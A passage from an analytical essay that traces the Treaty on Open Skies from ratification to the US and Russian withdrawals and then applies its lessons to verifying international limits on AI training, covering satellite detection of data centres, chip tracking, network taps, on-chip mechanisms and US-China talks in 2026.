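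The treaty could not take effect until 20 states had ratified it, including Canada, Hungary and every state with a quota of eight or more. Any of the larger members could therefore delay the treaty for all the others. The US Senate approved it after a few minutes of floor debate and with no opposing votes, according to Bell and Wier. Senators knew that American satellites could generally see more than the treaty's cameras, but they supported the treaty largely because European allies wanted it.

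Russia and Belarus were the last of the required states to finish ratifying the treaty. The last ratification document arrived on 2 November 2001, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, and the treaty took effect 60 days later, on 1 January 2002.

The commission began work when the treaty was signed, because some of the rules applied provisionally. During the decade-long wait, it settled technical questions left over from the negotiations, including the camera test, and crews made trial flights. But the equipment aged while the parliaments deliberated. The treaty specifies black-and-white film for its main cameras, and American crews were still using film in 2018.

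### The flights

By the end of 2018 the parties had made 1,426 flights, according to Bell and Wier, or somewhat more than 80 a year. This was well below the total of 225 that the original quotas allowed. More than 500 were American or allied flights over Russia, and the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States.

One of the Russian flights crossed Washington in August 2017, passing near the White House, the Capitol and the Pentagon. Khrushchev is said to have thought in 1955 that Congress would never allow such a flight. Some Americans were alarmed when they learned what the plane was doing, but the flight was legal and the United States had agreed to it.

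Ukraine is the best example of the treaty's usefulness. In 2014, as Russian forces moved against the country, the United States and its allies used more than ten flights to photograph thousands of square miles of Ukrainian and Russian territory. European governments could share the pictures with one another without waiting for declassification, as they would have to with satellite images. In December 2018, after Russia had attacked Ukrainian ships near the Sea of Azov, an American aircraft made an additional flight over Ukraine in support of the country. Bell and Wier value the pictures for the diplomatic advantage they gave, but do not name any decision, in Moscow or elsewhere, that the pictures changed.

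The American contribution to the programme was large but increasingly unreliable. Graef (2020) writes in *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* that the United States often took European allies along on its aircraft and paid more than 12 percent of the commission's budget. Its two planes dated from the 1960s. In 2016, a cabin fire forced one crew to make an emergency landing during a mission over Russia, and in 2017 the United States failed to complete about a third of its planned missions there. Congress restricted funding for replacements in 2018, then provided nearly $150 million for two new aircraft a month later.

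### Kaliningrad and Georgia

Both main disputes concerned places where Russia's borders were unusual or contested. Kaliningrad is a Russian territory on the Baltic, cut off from the rest of the country by Lithuania and Poland. Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometres, saying that aircraft had zigzagged across the small territory and disrupted civilian traffic. A Polish flight in 2014 reportedly started the dispute.

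Bell and Wier say the limit has no basis in the treaty, and the text supports them. A state may set a special distance for a nearby detached territory only if its main airfields are too far away to serve it. An airfield is close enough if every point in the territory lies within 35 percent of its maximum flight distance, or 1,750 kilometres from Kubinka. Kaliningrad is only about 1,000 kilometres from Kubinka, so it does not qualify. Russia's complaint about air traffic may still have been genuine, but the treaty offered other ways to deal with it.

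The dispute over Georgia arose from the ten-kilometre rule. Russia recognises the breakaway Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states, which would make them countries outside the treaty. Since 2010 it has used the rule to ban flights along its border with them, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The United States and other parties considered the regions part of Georgia and rejected the ban. Both sides accepted the rule itself, so technical work on it could not have settled whether the regions belonged to Georgia.

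Georgia had its own way to retaliate, because the commission decides by consensus. According to BITS (2018), a security research centre in Berlin, Georgia refused to approve any distribution of flights for 2018 that included a Russian flight over its territory. The parties made no regularly scheduled flights that year, but agreed in October to resume them in 2019.

The United States concluded that Russia was not meeting its obligations and restricted Russian flights over Hawaii, where the Pacific Fleet is based, and over missile defence sites in Alaska. In 2018 it also briefly blocked approval of a new Russian aircraft with digital cameras. Some disputes ended in agreement, including one over how low aircraft could fly over Chechnya. Russia was not alone in closing territory, since Turkey kept a Russian flight away from the Syrian border in 2016.

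### Two withdrawals

President Donald Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations. The Fulcrum, an American news site, reported that Russia denied the violations and that European allies without satellites comparable to America's urged the United States to stay. Any party may leave after six months' notice, and the American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020.

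Russia then asked the remaining parties to promise that they would let it fly over all their territory, including any American bases, and would not pass pictures of Russia to the United States. The treaty already required the first, but the second was harder to guarantee because most of these states were American allies. President Vladimir Putin said openly that NATO members would make everything available to Washington.

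A month after the United States left the treaty, Russia demanded that the other parties make a legally binding commitment to its terms by 1 January 2021. Graef reports that 16 European states refused but offered to keep talking in the commission. In 1990, smaller countries had fought for every party's right to see every picture. Once the United States had left, that right became a reason for Russia to leave too, because American officials might get the pictures without opening their own country to flights.

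As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the US withdrawal, but rejoining would probably have required the approval of two thirds of the Senate. In March 2021 his State Department told allies that returning to a treaty Russia was violating would send the wrong message. In May it told Moscow that the United States would not rejoin. Russia gave formal notice in June and left on 18 December 2021.

### The treaty in 2025 and 2026

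The treaty is still in force. The OSCE's official page, *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, listed 32 parties in November 2026 and described the commission's monthly meetings in Vienna. The German foreign ministry's disarmament report for 2025 included a table of measures under the treaty.

The current purpose of the flights is harder to identify. Twenty-eight of the 32 parties belong to NATO, whose members do not use their quotas to observe one another. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Belarus had relied on Russian aircraft, and Graef reported in 2022 that Belarus would neither make nor accept flights that year. Ukraine has been at war since Russia invaded in February 2022. Almost a third of all flights used to be over Russia and Belarus, including more than half of Canada's.

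Graef describes proposals to use the treaty for other purposes, such as environmental monitoring or disaster relief. Germany did something similar outside the treaty in July 2021, when it used its new Open Skies plane to photograph flood damage in the west of the country.

### Was it worth having once satellites existed?

American critics thought the United States could get the same or better pictures from its satellites, and that its allies could use American intelligence or buy commercial images. The argument about allies grew stronger with time. When the treaty was signed, most of its members had no realistic way to buy detailed pictures of Russian bases. By 2017 the treaty's cameras were less sharp than images on commercial sale, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation acknowledged in a fact sheet supporting the treaty. In 2016 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency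 raised a different worry, that Russia might learn too much by processing digital pictures of the United States. Bell and Wier reply that Russia could do the same with commercial images, so this worry is hard to reconcile with the claim that commercial images are a good substitute for the flights.

Bell and Wier also argue that aircraft can choose their routes and double back, while satellites follow predictable orbits, which gives a country days to move its equipment. This is partly right, but the host of a treaty flight also had days to prepare, though without knowing the route, and the rules against circling limited how closely an aircraft could study one place.

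Their better argument is that Open Skies photographs were easier to trust than American satellite images. The United States had made false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war, so other governments had reason to doubt what it said its satellite images showed. Russia could not easily dismiss an Open Skies photograph, because its officers had been on the plane, it could have a copy from the same negative, and it had signed the report. Commercial images don't come with this confirmation from the country photographed. The treaty also let small states choose where to take photographs without asking a larger ally.

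The treaty was probably worth its modest cost to states such as Poland and Norway, at least until Russia left. For the United States, the photographs mostly supplemented other intelligence, and their main benefit was that it could show them to others. Marquardt's 2005 judgement that the treaty's contribution was negligible fits American intelligence needs better than Polish or Norwegian ones.

Eisenhower intended his plan to prevent a surprise attack, but there is little evidence that the treaty prevented any attack. Russia used force against Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 while it was a party to the treaty. By the winter of 2021–22, the treaty flights over Russia had ended, but newspapers around the world published commercial satellite photographs of Russian troops gathering near Ukraine. Russia invaded even though it had lost much of the advantage of surprise.

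## What the case means for AI verification proposals prepared in advance

Satellites can photograph data centres as easily as they can photograph troops, but the pictures do not show what the computers inside are doing. This is the main difficulty in verifying limits on AI. Most proposals concern training, in which thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to produce a new AI model. An agreement might ban training runs that use more than a certain number of calculations, require governments to announce such runs, or require safety tests before a company releases the resulting model.

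Researchers began to design such checks before governments had any agreement to verify. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, traces the field to a paper published in 2020, a month before OpenAI released GPT-3. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) looked for lessons in three types of nuclear agreement. Two long surveys followed in July 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of agreement states could verify.

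### Looking from outside

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Six would use satellites to look for undeclared data centres, and five would also use aircraft or drones. Data centres can be recognised by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers beside a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive features.

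Flights like those Eisenhower proposed would add little to AI verification, even if China and the United States agreed to them. Satellites already work for large sites and need nobody's consent, though they show only what is visible from space. In one test, a program for finding data centres in satellite images identified every site above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Aircraft would take sharper pictures from better angles, but they would also show only the outside, and a country with something to hide could refuse them its airspace.

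A government could also disguise a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Sites that large matter because the largest models took tens of thousands of chips to train, as Harack and colleagues reported in 2025.

### Counting the chips

Another approach is to track the chips themselves, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An agreement could require every new chip to have an identity number from the factory and to be tracked to a registered data centre.

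In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) thinks a registry would take engineering work but no fundamental research. Monitors would also have to confirm that a chip was where its owner claimed. To show this, the chip could exchange coded messages with several dozen servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay in each exchange limits how far the chip can be from that server. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up this system and running it for several years would cost less than a million dollars.

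Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest but that something like a million would remain unaccounted for. That is enough to fill roughly a hundred data centres of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

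A count would reveal how much computing power each country has, and perhaps where it is, but the two main rivals would not be equally exposed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The Chinese government might not want the US government to know exactly how far behind China is, or how many chips it has obtained despite American export controls.

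### Declarations and inspectors

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a deliberately demanding agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. Laboratories and data-centre operators would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if the figures did not match.

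Governments may hesitate to demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, therefore proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, without any state having to make an accusation.

Ansari classifies physical inspection as usable now. Baker and colleagues think staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers could also start with little preparation, but would work only if enough people knew about a violation and were willing to talk.

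Inspectors are also likely to learn more than they need to. Someone checking whether a run stayed under its limit might discover how the chips are connected, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings do military work. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive equipment, which any government could do without waiting for a treaty.

### Checking what a data centre computes

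Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about devices placed outside the AI chips, such as taps on network cables. Suppose China wants to show the United States that one of its data centres did only permitted work. Devices on the network would record the traffic and turn it into a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that identifies data without revealing it. China would later bring the original data to a neutral data centre that the two countries had built and guarded together.

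Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitment and then run American tests on it. For example, they might repeat part of the training to see whether it gave the same result. The United States would learn whether the work passed but would not see the data, and China would not see the tests.

Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce the network devices in as little as several months, and that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years. Both estimates assume serious effort and a neutral data centre, which did not exist when they wrote. Baker and colleagues, who are more cautious, found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but expect that cheats could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

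Engineers have begun small-scale testing. In mid-2026 Amodo was building a pilot system that repeats computations to check them, with taps on one rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing was running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for a device that would record a data centre's traffic with the outside world. Going from one rack to a training run on thousands of chips is still a large step.

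A narrower kind of check has already worked. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on private data that they did not reveal to one another. Such exchanges use technologies like confidential computing, in which a chip hides data even from the machine's owner. Harack considers confidential computing adequate for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not have attacks by great powers in mind.

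### Mechanisms inside the chip

A chip could also do the monitoring itself. Ansari describes a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which software on each chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model being trained and compute a digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors would later check the company's account of the training against the logs from a sample of chips. Other designs would count a chip's calculations and stop it when it had used up its allowance. The extra circuitry is small. One design adds 10,000 security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each, for a total of 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

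These mechanisms are much further from use than network taps. Ansari reports that nobody has a working prototype of a secure on-chip meter, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to become widespread.

Such a meter might reveal only one number. But Chinese officials would have to believe that an American-designed chip contained nothing else, and Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it. China could insist on using Chinese chips, much as Russia could supply the aircraft under the Treaty on Open Skies, but American officials would then have the same worry about those chips. A remote off-switch would be even harder to accept, since whoever controlled it could disable another country's computers.

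### Which designs reveal least

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off to AI and concludes that the inspected state should be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. In theory, checking commitments in a neutral data centre reveals very little, because the other side receives only a verdict. Satellites reveal even less, but they cannot show whether a run broke a rule.

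Daley suspects that even narrow verdicts would not stay harmless. A long series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and future AI tools could extract more from stored records than anyone can today. A government that fears this will hand over less data. Its rival will then be less sure it is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement will demand more access. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

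Daley's warning draws on the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspection. But the cycle is not inevitable. The limits on Open Skies cameras helped negotiators agree, even though those limits reduced what each side could learn.

Several modest checks may also be easier to accept than one very intrusive one. If two independent methods each catch 45 percent of violations, together they catch about 70 percent. That would be just enough to deter cheating in the example invented earlier to illustrate Coe and Vaynman's model. This holds only if the methods are independent, and a single well-placed accomplice might defeat both.

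### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI but have not agreed to limit it. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the first talks took place by September, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal from that month for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

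Trump and Xi met again in Washington a few days later. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026), but the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

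After another summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

An incident channel is a confidence-building measure. It sets no limits, so it is closer to Eisenhower's offer than to the treaties most AI verification researchers have in mind. Neither government's text on the channel includes a way to check whether the other is reporting honestly. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings could be a useful bargain in itself, because both countries could keep developing AI while reducing the risk of being surprised.

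### The four explanations applied to AI

Trachtenberg's account of 1955 gives reason for pessimism about AI verification. He argued that Soviet leaders would never sign an agreement that fixed them in second place, and a common ceiling on training could do the same to China if the United States was ahead when it took effect. Daley argues that if a large lead in AI would give lasting dominance, the country in front has no reason to let its rival watch. Better sensors would not help in either case. The talks of 2026 do little to test this view, since neither government gives up any advantage by agreeing to an incident channel.

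If the main obstacle is what inspections would expose, technical work can help much more. Inspections would reveal that China has less computing power, while the United States has more valuable methods to protect. Identical inspection rights would therefore carry different risks for each country, as they would have for the United States and the Soviet Union in 1955. Designers can reduce both risks by making inspections confirm compliance without revealing anything else in the building.

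Jones's explanation concerns leaders and the agencies beneath them. Trump's remarks in September and November show that a president's public position can change in about two months. But a leader who wanted an agreement would still face many possible objectors. Daley lists laboratories, cloud companies, chip manufacturers, export-control officials and intelligence agencies, each with its own secrets. The failed coup of 1991 removed many Soviet opponents of Open Skies from office, but a change of government would leave private AI companies in place.

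In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Reuters. The signatories wanted the means to slow down in case it became necessary, much as the Quantico panel wanted to learn whether inspection worked before anyone limited weapons.

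The explanation that Bush turned to an already known idea is the most relevant to Trump's phrase "joint guardrails". Officials who have to give the phrase some content may need a ready proposal as much as Bush did in 1989. At least one complete text is available, an agreement drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research.

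That draft is ambitious. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would require monitoring groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s, while satellites reliably find only sites with about 10,000. A promise by governments to notify each other before very large training runs would be much easier to explain at a summit, and could later use some of the same equipment.

### Should designers wait for political will?

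There is a serious case that this work is premature. AMC Insights (2026), in an essay on the history of arms treaties, reports that states made no new agreements with verified compliance in the 2000s. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The essay concludes that verification requires mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability, and that this moment has passed.

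Many verification researchers accept that verification depends on political will. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) begins by assuming substantial political will. Harack and colleagues write that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without political will, and Daley writes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. The Open Skies record supports this view, since better procedures did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept the proposal in 1955 and 1956.

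Verification plausibly requires both sides to want a limit, but it is doubtful that it requires trust. The superpowers used satellites to monitor the 1972 arms agreements precisely because they did not trust each other. Both sides may also come to want a limit suddenly. Baker and colleagues point out that governments cooperated quickly after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they expect that a near-disaster involving AI could have the same effect. Negotiators would then have to choose from methods that already worked.

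Harack and colleagues argue that verification can make possible agreements that fear of cheating would otherwise prevent. They cite the INF Treaty, and the change in American inspection proposals during the 1980s supports their argument. But Reagan already wanted to eliminate the missiles. Better verification can remove a reason for refusing an agreement, but there is much less evidence that it can make a government want one.

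Preparing early also carries risks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification systems could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs them. Researchers could also spend years on a treaty that never comes, as Canadians did with the PAXSAT satellites. These risks are good reasons to start with small trials, but weaker reasons to delay work, especially on equipment that governments could not obtain quickly.

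### How long new chips would take to spread

Mechanisms built into chips have the longest delay, because they cover only chips made after the design is ready. Josh You, in Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimated in October that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. A verifier cares about all the chips in use, but Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth of total computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year, or a doubling about every 8.7 months. Nine months is therefore a reasonable figure for both sales and total capacity.

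Suppose every new chip carries the mechanism from a certain day, and set the world's installed computing power on that day to 1. After t months the total is 2^(t/9), and the old chips still account for 1, so the share covered is 1 − 2^(−t/9).

| Months after the first chips ship | Total computing power | Old chips without the mechanism | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
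| 18 | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 27 | 8 | 1 | 87.5% |

The calculation assumes that growth continues at the same rate, that every manufacturer in every country adopts the mechanism at once, that the mechanism works, and that nobody retires old chips. Retirements would raise the covered share if owners destroyed the chips rather than hiding them. The other assumptions raise the estimate. If a fifth of new capacity lacked the mechanism, coverage after 27 months would be 70 percent. If computing power doubled only every 18 months, coverage would be about 65 percent. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant.

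Even in the last row, the uncovered eighth equals all the AI computing power that existed when the first new chips shipped. Inspectors would still have to find and watch those older chips, or fit devices around them.

The delay also includes development time, which the table leaves out. With 18 months to 4 years of development, reaching 87.5 percent coverage would take 3.75 to 6.25 years. If governments agreed to stop making AI chips before the mechanism was ready, no new chips would carry it and coverage would stay at zero, so the mechanism has to be ready first for this kind of agreement.

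Open Skies did not require such a long lead time. The two American aircraft were modified Boeing 707s, as Bell and Wier note, and the parties could fit and test cameras after agreeing on the rules. Similarly, engineers could attach some AI verification equipment, such as network taps and power sensors, to many existing data centres. Governments could therefore wait to install it until an agreement was in sight, but they would need to do the research and testing earlier.

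### Designs that go out of date

Building early carries the opposite risk, that the system will be outdated before it is used. Missiles made Eisenhower's plan much less valuable within a few years, and AI is changing faster than weapons did then. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that an agreement would have to lower its computation threshold over time. Smaller data centres, which are the hardest to find, could then be used to break the agreement.

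One proposed mechanism, a limit on the speed of the links between chips, is losing its value before anyone has built it. Some American proposals include this limit so that buyers could not combine chips into clusters large enough for advanced training. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models on computers spread across continents and joined by ordinary internet connections. These models had up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Daley adds that some models gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a limit on training would not cover.

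Unlike software, parts of a chip can't be updated, so if researchers found a weakness in encryption built into the hardware, owners would have to replace the chips. A mechanism that took six years to reach most of the world's chips might also, by then, enforce a rule written for an earlier kind of AI. The safest functions to build early are general ones, such as a reliable record of how much a chip has computed, because negotiators could use them for different rules later.

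### Who could test the designs together

Tests that involve only one side may not persuade the other. Daley's preferred model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that states later used in the treaty banning all nuclear tests. The group's work shows that scientists from rival countries can do useful work before their governments agree on a treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Companies, government agencies and independent scientists would measure what each system detects, how quickly, and what information it leaks.

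*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) is a modest start. The paper brings together researchers from China and the West and discusses options for developing verification methods that both countries could trust. The joint experiments have yet to be done.

A smaller country could also help, as Hungary did with its trial flight. A government with one suitable data centre could invite American and Chinese engineers to install their verification devices and try to defeat each other's. The host would gain some influence over the rules, and neither great power would have to open its own facilities first. The trial would prove less than one on Chinese or American soil, because the host's secrets would be less valuable.

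The choice of sponsor matters because a rival may treat a proposal as a trap. But Open Skies survived even though both Eisenhower's advisers and Bush used it to pressure Moscow. An American proposal designed to make China look evasive might likewise do little permanent harm to the idea of AI verification.

Early preparation could still waste time. The monitored chips in the table reach 87.5 percent of the total only if Chinese manufacturers use the mechanism too. If Beijing saw it as an American weapon, Chinese companies would probably build chips without it, and no one could add it to those chips later, even if relations improved. Sponsors would do better to publish the design, invite others to try to break it, and offer the same inspection of American hardware that they ask of China.

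### Where the comparison breaks down

Few writers on AI verification discuss Open Skies, and most look to nuclear treaties. AMC Insights (2026) is an exception. It scores treaties by the intensity of their verification to draw lessons for AI. Open Skies receives 36.47, above the average for agreements in high-risk areas and about twice the 18.82 of the Biological Weapons Convention. The score reflects how much observation the treaty arranged. But Open Skies set no limits on weapons, so its parties had less reason to cheat than the parties to an AI agreement would have. Its success in arranging flights is therefore weak evidence that states would accept equally intensive checks on something they badly want to build.

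Governments controlled the bases that Eisenhower wanted to photograph, whereas private companies run many AI data centres. These companies compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals, so they would have to protect trade secrets from each other during any inspection. However, only a few companies make the chips, which gives AI negotiators an advantage that nobody had in 1955, when no small group of companies supplied both superpowers' bombers.

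Timing also matters more for AI verification than it did for Open Skies. Occasional flights were often enough because an army gathering for an attack stays visible for weeks, and a tank that a crew misses on one flight is probably still there two months later. A forbidden training run ends with a file that its owners can copy, so monitors who discover the run only afterwards may learn exactly who broke the agreement and still be unable to recover the model.
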